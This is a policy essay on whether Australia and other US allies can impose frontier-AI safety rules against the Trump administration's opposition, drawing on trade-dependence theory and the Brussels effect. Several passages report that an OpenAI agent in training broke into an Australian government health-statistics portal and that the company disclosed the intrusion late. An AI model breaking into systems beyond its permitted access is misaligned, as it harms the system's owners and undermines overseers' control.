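# Can national governments respond to AI risks independently of the United States? Australia and other allied states

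## What it would mean for a government to respond independently

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, and most of those companies are American and subject first to American law. People and industries in other countries use the models too, and computer systems there can be damaged when a model does something its developer did not intend. Some of these countries' governments now want their own rules, but the administration of President Donald Trump opposes international regulation of AI and has considerable power over what US allies can buy, sell and use.

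Events in November 2026 illustrate the difficulty. On 10 November Australia announced binding safety rules for frontier AI companies, with a bill due in parliament in early 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht* (2026). On 19 November Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and added, "we won't allow that to happen, frankly" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Between the two dates, Australia and nine other countries signed a US-led declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

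This may not have been an act of defiance followed by a warning. A national statute is not obviously "globalist", and Trump did not mention Australia's plan in the remarks that both outlets reported. He could have meant treaties and United Nations bodies, or any foreign rule that slows an American developer, and allied ministers have to guess which.

Australia is a middle power, meaning a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that is neither the United States nor China. Middle powers have few frontier developers of their own, mostly because they have less money to invest. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a think-tank paper on how Europe, Japan and South Korea might keep some freedom of choice, cites an estimate that private American AI investment was nearly $286 billion in 2025. That is more than 23 times the Chinese figure, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed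 funding. Five American companies together expect capital spending above $700 billion in 2026. The European Union's programme for very large AI computing centres is nominally worth 30 billion euros, but most of that is private money that has yet to arrive. The South Korean science ministry counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea.

### Four separate abilities

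Independence, for a government in this position, means policy autonomy: the ability to choose, pass and enforce a policy that a stronger state opposes, at a cost it can bear. The last condition does much of the work, since any parliament can pass a law if nobody counts the consequences. Autonomy over AI takes at least four abilities:

1. to legislate against American wishes;
2. to keep access to American models, chips and cloud services after doing so;
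3. to make a developer comply when its offices, staff and computers are abroad;
4. to understand the systems well enough to know whether the developer has complied.

Governments may have some of these but lack others. The European Union has a market that American companies want, and Brookings acknowledges that access to it has changed how the large ones behave. The EU can therefore get some compliance from foreign developers, but this does not guarantee it access to their technology. The same paper calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is building Japanese models for robotics and industry, and should leave the country with many people who understand such systems. But its planned computing cluster will run on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which expose it to American jurisdiction. That jurisdiction has already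 disrupted access to AI: in June 2026, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for every user.

Australia's own recent trouble was with a developer's compliance. An OpenAI agent broke into a government health-statistics portal in June 2026. The company told the government in September, by a message to a generic inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). Australia was free to legislate throughout those months and had not lost access to anything, but OpenAI did not feel obliged to notify it promptly and directly.

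Even an allied government's ability to understand a model depends partly on American procedure. While the White House was drafting its June 2026 order on testing models before release, the industry reportedly feared that a long American review could stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the final order cut the review window to 30 days. Allied testing could have been weakened as a side effect of a domestic timetable, though nobody in the dispute seems to have intended that.

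### When an ally's policy matches Washington's

Suppose a government drafts a mandatory AI law, shelves it, and publishes voluntary guidance of the kind the White House prefers. It may have done this because of American pressure or because its ministers changed their minds for their own reasons. Showing that the United States constrained the government requires evidence about what the government would have done had the United States been indifferent.

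Some scholars treat alignment as a tactic. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, compares South Korea, Singapore and India and argues that technologically capable states between the two great powers delay commitments, align selectively and act as go-betweens to keep their options open. On that account, a government that joins one American scheme may be doing so to gain room to ignore another. Australia signed the US-led declaration five days after announcing its AI rules, which fits this account rather well. But a government under pressure would also like to explain its actions this way, so this account needs evidence as much as the coercion account does.

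Divergence from US policy doesn't prove independence either. An ally may legislate freely because the US government has not noticed, does not care, or expects the law to have no effect. Australia has so far faced very few consequences from making an announcement without introducing a bill.

Four explanations compete whenever an ally's policy converges on the American one, and each should leave different traces.

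An open threat is the easiest kind of American pressure to establish. An American official threatens a specific penalty, and the allied government then changes course. The evidence is a speech, a tariff notice or a diplomatic letter, and the case is much stronger if the government restores the policy once the threat ends. Brookings lists what Washington could use against a joint middle-power effort: licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts, pressure through security relationships, and tariff powers over semiconductors. The list is a forecast of what the United States might do and should not count as evidence that it has made such threats.

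Anticipation means that a government drops or softens a policy because it expects retaliation, before anyone has made a threat. This is much harder to detect, because the public record shows only the absence of a policy. Convincing evidence would be cabinet papers, briefing notes or a former minister's account showing that officials weighed the American reaction before any American had commented. Brookings warns middle powers against backing away from every independent initiative for fear of seeming anti-American. It also describes a case on the border between threat and anticipation. In August Reuters reported a draft State Department letter telling dozens of governments that commitment to Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, ruled out membership of "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the department would ever send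 it. An unsent letter is not a threat, but a minister who reads about it may still change policy in response. Anticipation could explain any absence of policy, so without documents there is no particular reason to prefer it to other explanations.

Competition for investment can produce the same retreat with no American official involved. A government that wants data centres may trim its rules because investors could build elsewhere. Australia has presented itself as a prime site for data centres, and OpenAI is involved in building a very large one outside Sydney. If investment is the cause, we would expect ministers to relax rules that raise investors' costs, such as those on energy, planning or copyright, whether or not the White House objects to them, and to make the same concessions to Japanese or Korean investors. If ministers make concessions only to American companies, and only on matters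 the US government has complained about, investment is probably not the only cause.

Agreement or domestic politics is the dullest explanation and, I suspect many ministers would say, the most common one.

A government may agree with the United States because its ministers share the American view, or because voters and local industries push them towards it. It shows that it decided independently if its position predates the American one or survives when the American one changes. In Australia, domestic politics currently pushes towards regulation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese defended the new rules by saying that "social licence is absolutely critical".

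Several of these causes can operate at once, and the best way to separate them is to look at how allies behaved when American policy changed. The one sharp change came on 20 January 2025, when Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on safe AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. If an ally wanted binding rules until that month and stopped calling for them soon afterwards, that is some evidence of threat or anticipation, but there is almost none if the ally had already chosen voluntary guidance under Biden. The test is imperfect because competition for AI investment was changing over the same period.

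### Which American policy?

All of this assumes there is one American policy to follow. The federal executive does aim fairly steadily to avoid compulsory rules. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, it proposed exporting American AI to allies and kept the United States involved in the United Nations, the G7 and similar bodies, but complained that some of them had pushed "burdensome regulations", as the law firm Steptoe recounts in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. Trump made the same objection more bluntly in his APEC speech.

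The policy for pursuing that aim has been less steady. In early May 2026 the administration was considering requiring government clearance for some frontier models before release, and Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to the review of new drugs, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary testing and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. A source told Axios that some of those involved had pushed to make the testing compulsory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). An ally trying to match US policy in May might have started drafting a licensing law.

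Then came the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's preferred term for AI. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

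- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that oversees the rest.

The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Its text leaves open the possibility that Congress or regulators might later turn the measures into law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method.

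The Accord has much in common with Australia's proposal. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties in the Australian proposal, including security controls, risk management and independent evaluation, and the companies have promised Trump versions of these three. Australia would add rapid incident reports to its government, published safety frameworks, a regulator and "significant penalties". The two governments therefore disagree less about what a careful developer should do than about whether anyone, especially a foreign government, may compel developers to do it.

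California, New York and Illinois already have frontier safety laws, and California also requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The federal administration has tried to stop such laws. A December 2025 order created a task force to challenge them in court and directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it judged onerous. Key parts of that effort stalled, and the states kept legislating. The Senate had earlier voted 99 to 1 against a broad proposal to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

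California's example is useful evidence of how far White House opposition reaches, but it applies only partly to allies. Australia lacks California's protections under the US Constitution and its members of Congress, and the president has far more freedom over tariffs and export licences than over the powers of a state. Still, an ally that copied California would be following American law while defying the American president.

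Congress may complicate matters further. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and a 56–44 Senate majority in the November midterms, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The bill closest to Australia's plan is the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That power goes beyond anything in the Australian announcement. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the bill, is reworking it so that it would override only weaker state laws.

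At the most restrictive end, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause the development of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department had safety rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both the House and Senate versions are in committee.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Lawmakers have not agreed on the core measures or on whether federal rules should override state ones, the Associated Press reported in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Trump can veto any bill they pass, and the new majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto, so any law he opposes would need many Republican votes.

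If Congress enacts something like the FRONTIER Act, most of Australia's proposed duties would duplicate what the same companies already had to do under US law, and the dispute would narrow to who receives the incident reports and who may impose fines. If Congress deadlocks, Australia would be legally requiring what the US government has only invited companies to promise.

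## The view that allied governments must follow Washington

Some analysts think an ally has little to gain from writing its own rules for American developers, whatever Congress decides. They object that a government that relies on a stronger one for technology, trade and defence could lose more in a quarrel than it would gain from the rules. They do not usually argue that such rules are unlawful or badly designed.

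The full argument has four steps:

1. An ally depends on the United States for frontier models, the chips that run them, export markets and military protection.
2. The US government can link these things, answering a policy it dislikes in one area with a penalty in another.
3. The expected loss from such a penalty is larger than the gain from a national AI rule.
4. A prudent government will therefore conform, often before any American official has asked it to.

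Allied governments clearly depend on American AI. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI is in American or Chinese hands, and American and Chinese developers built all fifty of the highest-ranked foundation models. An ally that lost access to American models would lose office productivity, and it might also have to defend its networks with worse AI than its attackers have. Attackers could still get near-frontier capability by abusing commercial accounts or by using open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run.

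Nobody has the figures needed to tell whether defying Washington would cost a country more than it gained. Suppose, for illustration, that ministers see a 5% chance of American retaliation that would cost the country A$20 billion. The expected loss is A$1 billion, so the law has to be worth at least that much. It might not be, because its benefit is only what it adds to developers' existing duties under Californian law and the promises they made in the White House Accord. If the chance of retaliation is 0.5% instead, the law needs to be worth only A$100 million.

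A state may conform without being asked even if it doesn't fear another government. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that dependence on foreign providers can limit a state's choices without formal political coercion. A minister whose hospitals run on an American model has reason to be careful with its developer, apart from any concern about Trump.

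### Weaponized interdependence

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, credits Albert Hirschman with the idea that trade dependence gives a large state political power. He argued in 1945 that such a state can steer commerce towards smaller partners and then exploit their reliance on it. Hirschman described power over one partner at a time, while the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) looked at whole networks in *Weaponized Interdependence*.

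A network in their sense consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. New members tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most ties, so a few nodes grow into hubs without anyone having to plan it. In 1973, a group of European and American banks set up SWIFT, the messaging service that carries payment instructions between banks, largely because they did not want to depend on a system that a single New York bank was building. By 2016, SWIFT served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and leaving it had become very costly for a bank with international business.

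A state with legal or physical authority over a hub can exploit it in two ways. It can obtain information about everyone whose business passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building that let a few people observe all the others. It can also stop others from using the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

But a state with authority over the hub also needs laws and agencies that can give the order, and Farrell and Newman's two main cases differ on this point. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies, when they agreed, could both monitor users and exclude them. On the internet, the US government could get information from American companies without any ally's consent, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut another country off.

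Allies can suffer from this too. When Trump reimposed sanctions on Iran in May 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including some that might have had no presence in the United States. European governments protested, but they had little doubt that the United States controlled the financial network.

AI has several hubs, some of them outside the United States. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) lists the main ones: ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines; TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of advanced chips; a few Korean and American suppliers of high-bandwidth memory; Nvidia, which designs the leading processors; and the few companies that run global cloud platforms.

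Frontier models probably fit the theory better than any of these. A processor that has already reached Sydney keeps working if the US government bans further shipments, but a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers from a whole country at once. Anton Leicht observes in *Import Imperatives*, an essay on how middle powers should buy AI, that customers cannot stockpile AI capability. The US government also has legal power over access. As a commentary on the legal news site Mondaq explains, US export regulations set the terms on which people outside the country can use models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5. The export-control directive of June 2026 showed how quickly such powers can take effect.

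The panopticon effect gets less attention in the AI debate but may matter more to a government from day to day. When a ministry sends documents to an American model, they pass through an American company, and Farrell and Newman's internet case suggests that the US government could demand some of what that company holds. Running an open-weight model on local machines avoids both this exposure and the risk of a cut-off, but according to Leicht, open models are usually a generation behind the frontier.

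The United States also depends on other countries. American chip designers need Taiwanese factories, and those factories need Dutch machines, so Taiwan and the Netherlands could withhold supplies. Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage over AI development, though he thinks using it would be economically suicidal. In a later essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell argues that the United States is now learning what it is like to have other countries use its dependence against it. This leverage is of little help to Australia, which owns none of the hubs on the list.

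The theory explains how a state could coerce its partners. It does not tell us that the state would do so over a safety law, and the costs of doing so vary a great deal. Leicht distinguishes three things an AI exporter might do to a customer:

- raise prices or withhold the best version of a model;
- squeeze supply, as oil exporters do, perhaps because it wants the computing power for something else;
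- cut the customer off altogether.

He calls the last a "nuclear option", because it would wreck the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. A squeeze is much less damaging to the exporter, which can blame a shortage. But a squeeze that looks like a shortage is a poor threat, because ministers cannot give in if they do not know what they are being punished for. Once American officials explain the connection, they can no longer blame a shortage. The pressure on an ally will therefore probably be open and fairly modest, such as a tariff or a delayed licence, and ministers who base their estimates on a total cut-off will overstate the expected loss.

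### Leicht's case against steering American developers

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* comes close to the view that allies must follow Washington, though its argument is narrower. It addresses AI safety advocates who hope that governments in Europe and elsewhere can influence how American and Chinese companies build frontier systems, a proposition Leicht calls "untenable in the world as it is today".

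His main evidence is the European Union's AI Act, which he describes as famously unpopular, repeatedly delayed and based on what people assumed about AI in 2023. He makes a partial exception for the rules on general-purpose models, and thinks the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice is a very effective tool. But he doubts the EU would enforce those rules once they became expensive for a developer, because the developer could quickly enlist the US administration. He is also unsure how much the European transparency duties add to SB 53, California's frontier safety law.

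Leicht thinks the conditions that once allowed foreign regulation of American companies to work have gone. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, succeeded partly because mid-level officials negotiated it before many people were paying attention, and companies had built their compliance systems by the time serious opposition arrived. Opposition to each later law has come sooner. Governments now treat AI as a strategic matter, American officials watch for anyone trying to compel their companies, and European governments fear retaliation. He doesn't expect a Democratic administration to be keen on foreign rules either.

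The obvious reply is that a national law can regulate market access rather than development, by setting a duty that a company must meet to sell in the country, wherever it is based. Australia's proposal would work this way, applying to frontier companies that wish to operate there. Leicht grants the legal distinction but thinks it makes little practical difference, because developers will not build a separate product for each market, and so a condition of entry to a vital market changes how they develop the product for everyone.

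This argument is more convincing for some duties than for others. Australia wants companies to maintain security controls across every stage of development, as Piper Alderman reports, and that would affect how engineers in San Francisco work. A duty to tell the Australian government promptly about a break-in would not, because the company would need only a contact number and someone responsible for calling it. Leicht's reply also assumes a market that the developer would not be willing to leave, which describes the EU much better than Australia. Because its market is smaller, Australia has less influence over how a model is built, but the White House also has less reason to object.

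He also objects that safety campaigns ask a country to use scarce leverage for the whole world's benefit. He would rather middle powers defended themselves against the misuse of AI, protected their economies and negotiated reliable imports. Australia's proposal does fairly well by this standard. The government announced it on the day it published the recommendations of its review into the OpenAI agent's intrusion, and much of the proposal concerns what a foreign company owes Australians when something goes wrong.

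Public attention had a different effect in Australia from the one Leicht describes. The intrusion made AI more politically prominent, and ministers responded by promising tougher rules instead of quietly retreating. But Leicht's prediction is about what governments do when enforcement becomes burdensome to an American company, and Australia has not yet faced that situation.

### Following by choice

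A government may also follow the United States because it likes the terms. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, treats alignment with a superpower as one of four respectable strategies. The others are specialising in one part of the supply chain, pooling resources with similar countries, and hedging by mixing suppliers.

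Chatham House describes an aligned state as one that commits itself fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs. Such a state can get the most advanced systems quickly, without paying to invent them or to manage several incompatible suppliers. Chatham House considers this the most rational option for some states with acute security threats, limited technical capacity or strong existing ties to a superpower, such as Australia's ties to the United States.

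The paper's example is the United Arab Emirates, the first international partner in Stargate, an American programme to build very large AI data centres. The UAE gave up hopes of full technological independence and received privileged access to American AI and a lot of infrastructure investment. It could bargain because it had capital, energy and a useful location. Chatham House regards the UAE as dependent but valued, and thinks the country won substantial concessions.

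This is an odd example for Australia. Chatham House does not describe the UAE as dropping a safety law in exchange for access, so the UAE's success does not show whether the US government would have refused the same deal to a country that had such a law. American inducements in the Asia-Pacific look small. A US official told APEC meetings early in 2026 that Washington had launched a $20 million fund to help partner economies adopt American AI, according to StratNews Global's *U.S. Promotes AI and Maritime Tech at APEC to Counter China*. A rich country seems unlikely to redesign its laws for a share of that fund.

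Advocates of alignment admit that it has drawbacks. A junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change, and may have to adopt its standards and regulations even when voters at home want something else. It also loses access to whatever the rival bloc controls. Even a willing ally may not get results. Leicht, who prefers American to Chinese suppliers and has co-written a report on how the United States could promote AI exports to allies, regrets that the UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal has stalled.

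Chatham House recommends "informed dependence". An ally should get written terms that specify what access it has and when the supplier may suspend it. It should also keep enough technical staff to monitor and evaluate the foreign systems it uses, and some way to end its dependence on them. This is sensible advice, and it makes aligning with Washington less different from regulating. A government that wants to know whether an imported model is safe to rely on needs people who can test it, even if the government has no power to fine the developer.

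Governments can also align on one subject and not another. Tran, who treats this as a deliberate strategy, accepts that complete non-alignment has become harder because shared networks of trade, technology and finance bind states so closely. Australia is attempting something similar. At the summit of Southeast Asian leaders in November, Albanese set out to promote Australia's AI safety standards to the region while helping the United States take control of AI supply chains from China, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026). He appears to regard supply chains and safety rules as separate questions, but the argument for following Washington depends on American officials refusing to separate them.

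### Does Washington tie AI rules to defence?

An Australian could argue for conformity on the grounds that the country relies on a single great power for protection, has no frontier developer of its own and wants American investment in data centres. The American AI companies have already promised the White House much of what an Australian law would require, so the law would add a little safety at some risk to relationships that matter far more. On this view, ministers would do better to raise incidents privately with the companies and the US government, and to adopt American standards as they appear.

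Attributing this reconstruction to the conservative Coalition, industry bodies or defence analysts would require evidence that they hold it, but parts of it have Australian support. The Mondaq commentary warns that overreaching standards could deter the investment Australia is trying to attract. But it also describes dependence on foreign models as a weakness to reduce, as does Albanese, who said in July that inaction would mean "subcontracting our sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". The Australian Computer Society (ACS), which represents technology workers, responded to the November announcement with a complaint about carrying out the policy. ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the society asked where the government would find competent testers.

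The argument is mainly about defence. Under the 2021 AUKUS agreement, the United States and Britain are to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Australia also shares intelligence with both countries, and with Canada and New Zealand, through the Five Eyes arrangement. If an AI law put either arrangement at serious risk, most Australian governments would drop the law whatever its merits.

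Neither Leicht's essays nor Chatham House's account of alignment cites a document that makes AUKUS or intelligence sharing conditional on an ally's AI rules. Brookings mentions pressure through security relationships only as something the United States might do. This is thin support for such an important premise, but it does not rule out a link, because one defence official can warn another without leaving a public record.

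At a meeting of commerce ministers and technology executives on 1 September 2026, the United States publicly urged members of the G20 group of large economies, including allies such as Australia, to take a hands-off approach to AI and avoid creating new rules, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). Australia announced its frontier AI rules ten weeks later.

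The United States has linked intelligence sharing to allies' technology policy before. In 2019 American officials warned allies, including Germany, that they might share less intelligence with countries that allowed the Chinese company Huawei to build their 5G networks, because China could use the equipment to spy on what they shared. An Australian duty to report incidents creates no comparable danger. Independent evaluation might come closer if the tests exposed details of a model that American agencies also use. The United States could defend an objection on those grounds in public much more easily than a threat to withhold submarines.

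Withholding submarines would also hurt the United States, which plans to operate some of its own from Western Australia under the same agreement. But American officials could raise AI rules in a defence meeting without threatening to withhold them, and an anxious minister might still infer that the submarines were at risk.

Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister and deputy prime minister, was one of the four ministers who announced the frontier rules. This is modest evidence that he had received no serious defence warning, since one would have given him good reason to stay away. But cabinet ministers support cabinet decisions in public, and announcing a plan carries little risk. The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider criminal law reform, which may be a harder test. One suggested offence would apply to a company that failed to take reasonable steps to prevent its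 model from doing harm. American officials may tolerate incident reports but object to the prosecution of an American company.

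## The view that a national government can set its own rules

The case for a government acting alone is partly legal and partly economic. States routinely apply their laws to what happens on their own territory, so prosecuting an American company over damage its model did in Australia would be legally quite ordinary, though diplomatically awkward. A government can also deny AI companies the customers, building sites and public contracts they want.

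### Jurisdiction over territory

A country's law can apply to a foreign developer that sells, builds or causes harm there. The Australian parliament relied on this when it passed the Digital Duty of Care, the November 2026 law that requires online services, including chatbots, to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Harm can be enough without a sale. OpenAI's agent was a prototype still in training when it entered the health-statistics portal, according to The Straits Times, so the intrusion was unrelated to serving an Australian customer. Courts have long accepted that a state may punish a crime that someone begins abroad and completes in its territory, such as a shooting across a border. The United States relies on a similar principle when it prosecutes foreign cartels for raising the prices Americans pay.

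The European Union has defended its rules on territorial grounds for years. In *Exporting Standards*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2014) writes that critics accuse the EU of "regulatory imperialism", and that the EU replies that it merely asks foreign companies to follow its rules in its home market.

This answer is weaker when a condition of entry covers conduct abroad. Bradford's example is a European rule that made airlines buy emission permits for every flight landing in the EU. Only about 9% of the emissions from a flight between San Francisco and London occurred in EU airspace, but the airline needed permits for the whole journey. The EU later suspended the rule for intercontinental flights after the United States and other countries objected. An Australian rule on how engineers in San Francisco secure a model during training would invite the same objection.

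Companies sometimes obey a foreign regulator. In September 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, warned the provider of three popular "nudify" services, which use AI to make fake naked pictures of real people. The provider, which was based in Britain according to Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators*, then withdrew all three from Australia. A regulator can also work through companies that have more at stake in the country. eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) reports that Apple and Google removed OmeTV, an app that pairs strangers for video chats, from their app stores after eSafety approached them about their legal obligations.

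These cases show that territorial law can work against companies with no obvious presence in the country. But few governments would want to defend a nudify service, and frontier developers have more powerful supporters.

### Customers, sites and contracts

Albanese (2026), in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, argued that "we can set the terms" because the AI industry needs land, energy and computing power. He announced mandatory rules for large new data centres. Their owners would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, put at least as much energy into it as they took out, and pay for any extra water infrastructure. An Office of AI in his department would coordinate the design of the Australian AI Standards, the national framework containing these rules.

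Albanese also warned that if Australia entered the global market as a scattering of states, councils and companies, "others will write the rules and - maybe - they will play by them". He was referring to this danger when he spoke of subcontracting sovereignty to foreign monopolies. He compared AI with broadband, where his government had legislated to keep the national network in public hands, and said a country that always depended on someone else would always be vulnerable.

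In this speech, sovereignty means both making the rules and owning some of the technology, but legislation can provide only the rules. The Perth USAsia Centre's *AI in Australia's interests* took the speech as approval for homegrown AI. Cori Stewart, who runs the robotics centre ARM Hub, told Information Age that foreign AI could "be turned off at the flick of a switch" unless Australia built its own. Stewart may well be right, but this is an argument for spending money on AI and doesn't establish whether Australia can enforce a safety law.

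Albanese was also less defiant than his best-known line suggests. He promised to consult Australia's trading partners on the framework, and he warned that the country could lose AI investment altogether if it tried to legislate for every possible risk. Belinda Dennett, head of the industry body Data Centres Australia, told Information Age that whether the laws attracted or deterred investment would depend on their detail.

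Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had already given him some reason for confidence. In October 2025, at the technology and culture festival SXSW Sydney, someone asked Lehane whether Australia might lose data-centre investment if it did not add the fair use exception to its copyright law that the Tech Council of Australia wanted. Lehane said no, and that OpenAI would be in the country "one way or the other", according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI executive says it will invest in Australia*.

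On 27 October the government ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would have made it easier to train AI on other people's work, as Morrissey, Mellifont and Kyung recount. A year later OpenAI was helping to build its data centre outside Sydney. The company stayed after losing that argument, but this doesn't show that it would stay whatever Australia did. Lehane was a visitor answering a question about copyright, he had good reason to be polite, and nobody had asked him about a safety regulator that could impose fines.

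Anthropic estimated from a February 2026 sample that Australia used its Claude chatbot more than four times as much as its working-age population would predict. Tarre (2026) reported in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* that by July the country ranked first in the world on that measure, at more than six times the predicted use. But a company deciding whether to stay in Australia will care more about total profit than use per person, and the country accounted for only 1.6% of worldwide traffic to Claude.ai in the February sample. Traffic is an imperfect guide to profit, since a large contract with one bank is worth more than thousands of free accounts.

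The government is also a customer, and ministers could write safety duties into its contracts without passing a law. Microsoft, for example, has signed a five-year agreement with Australia to modernise public services and strengthen cloud security, according to Digital Watch's *Australia moves to curb nudify tools after eSafety action*. But replacing a supplier becomes more expensive as more public services rely on it, so the government's threat to take its business elsewhere is most believable before it signs.

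### The Brussels effect

Bradford's theory explains how a single jurisdiction can regulate companies around the world without a treaty or threats. She calls this the Brussels effect because the EU does it most.

The effect takes two forms. In the *de facto* form, a company changes its product to satisfy the EU and then sells the same version everywhere, though no other government has asked it to. In the *de jure* form, other governments pass similar laws of their own. The first often leads to the second, because a company that has already paid to meet the strict rule wants its competitors at home to pay as well, so it lobbies for a similar law there.

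Bradford gives five conditions for a rule to spread through the market:

- **Market size:** companies would lose too much by giving up the jurisdiction's customers.
- **Regulatory capacity:** the government has the expertise to write good rules and the authority to punish companies that break them.
- **Strict standards:** the government wants tighter rules than other governments do.
- **Inelastic targets:** the rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, and not to something that can, such as capital.
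- **Non-divisibility:** the company cannot follow different rules in different markets, or would find it too expensive.

All five have to hold, and Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, maintained that only the EU met them.

Australia clearly fails on market size. This depends on the share of a company's sales that would be at risk, so even a very large economy can fail with a particular industry. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold virtually no cars in Europe, but European car rules did influence Korean and Japanese manufacturers, who sold many there. Australia's position with frontier developers looks more like Europe's with the American manufacturers, since only a small share of their sales would be at risk.

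Australia has some of the regulatory capacity it needs. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, can seek civil penalties of up to A$49.5 million, which shows that the country can give a technology regulator real powers. The AI safety regulator does not exist yet, and it is unclear how much expertise it would have.

Whether Australia's rules would be stricter than other countries' depends on the subject. Albanese wants artists to control whether AI companies may train on their work and at what price, and he said that no country had got this right yet. An Australian law that gave artists this control could be among the strictest anywhere. Australia's planned incident reports and safety frameworks resemble existing duties in California or the EU. Where two jurisdictions regulate the same conduct, companies that want a single standard adopt the stricter one, so Australian rules that only matched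 existing ones would change nothing outside Australia.

Rules on access to the market meet the condition of inelastic targets, because consumers will not leave Australia over a requirement that chatbots pass a safety evaluation. Rules on data centres mostly do not, since an investor can build in another country. Albanese said that Australia had to set its terms before companies built, and could not reopen negotiations later. In one respect a government is in a stronger position after construction, because a finished data centre cannot move. But changing the terms at that point would deter future investors.

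Some duties are harder than others for a company to comply with in only one country. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), written before the EU's AI Act passed, describes the problem of "early forking". If a rule affects an early stage of development, a company that wants compliant and non-compliant versions has to split the product at that stage and maintain both. No company would train a separate frontier model for 1.6% of the traffic, so a duty that changed training would either apply everywhere or drive the company out. A duty to report incidents to Canberra doesn't change the product, so companies would have no reason to extend it to other countries.

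In one small Australian example, a company changed its practice for all its users. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, had hosted models that Australians downloaded and used to make child sexual exploitation material. eSafety (2025) reported that, after it raised concerns, the platform changed its terms of service to require all account holders, wherever they lived, to take steps to minimise the risks of models they uploaded. This is a *de facto* effect, but the evidence that eSafety caused it comes from eSafety itself, and rewriting terms of service costs a company less than changing how it trains a model.

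Under Bradford's conditions, an Australian law will probably not govern frontier AI worldwide, but it could still work within Australia. Companies sometimes comply with EU rules in Europe while operating differently elsewhere, as they do with employment law. If Australia mainly wants to protect Australians, it only needs companies to prefer complying with its law to leaving the Australian market.

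### Comply, cut back or leave

According to Bradford, a foreign producer has an incentive to comply with a market's rules when the benefits of access outweigh the cost of adjusting. In a small market, the company also has to consider precedent. Accepting a rule in Australia makes it easier for larger countries to demand the same thing, and the company may lose more from that than from complying in Australia.

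Let π be the yearly profit from Australia before the new rule, C the extra cost of complying, and P the expected cost of the precedent. Complying is better than leaving if

π > C + P

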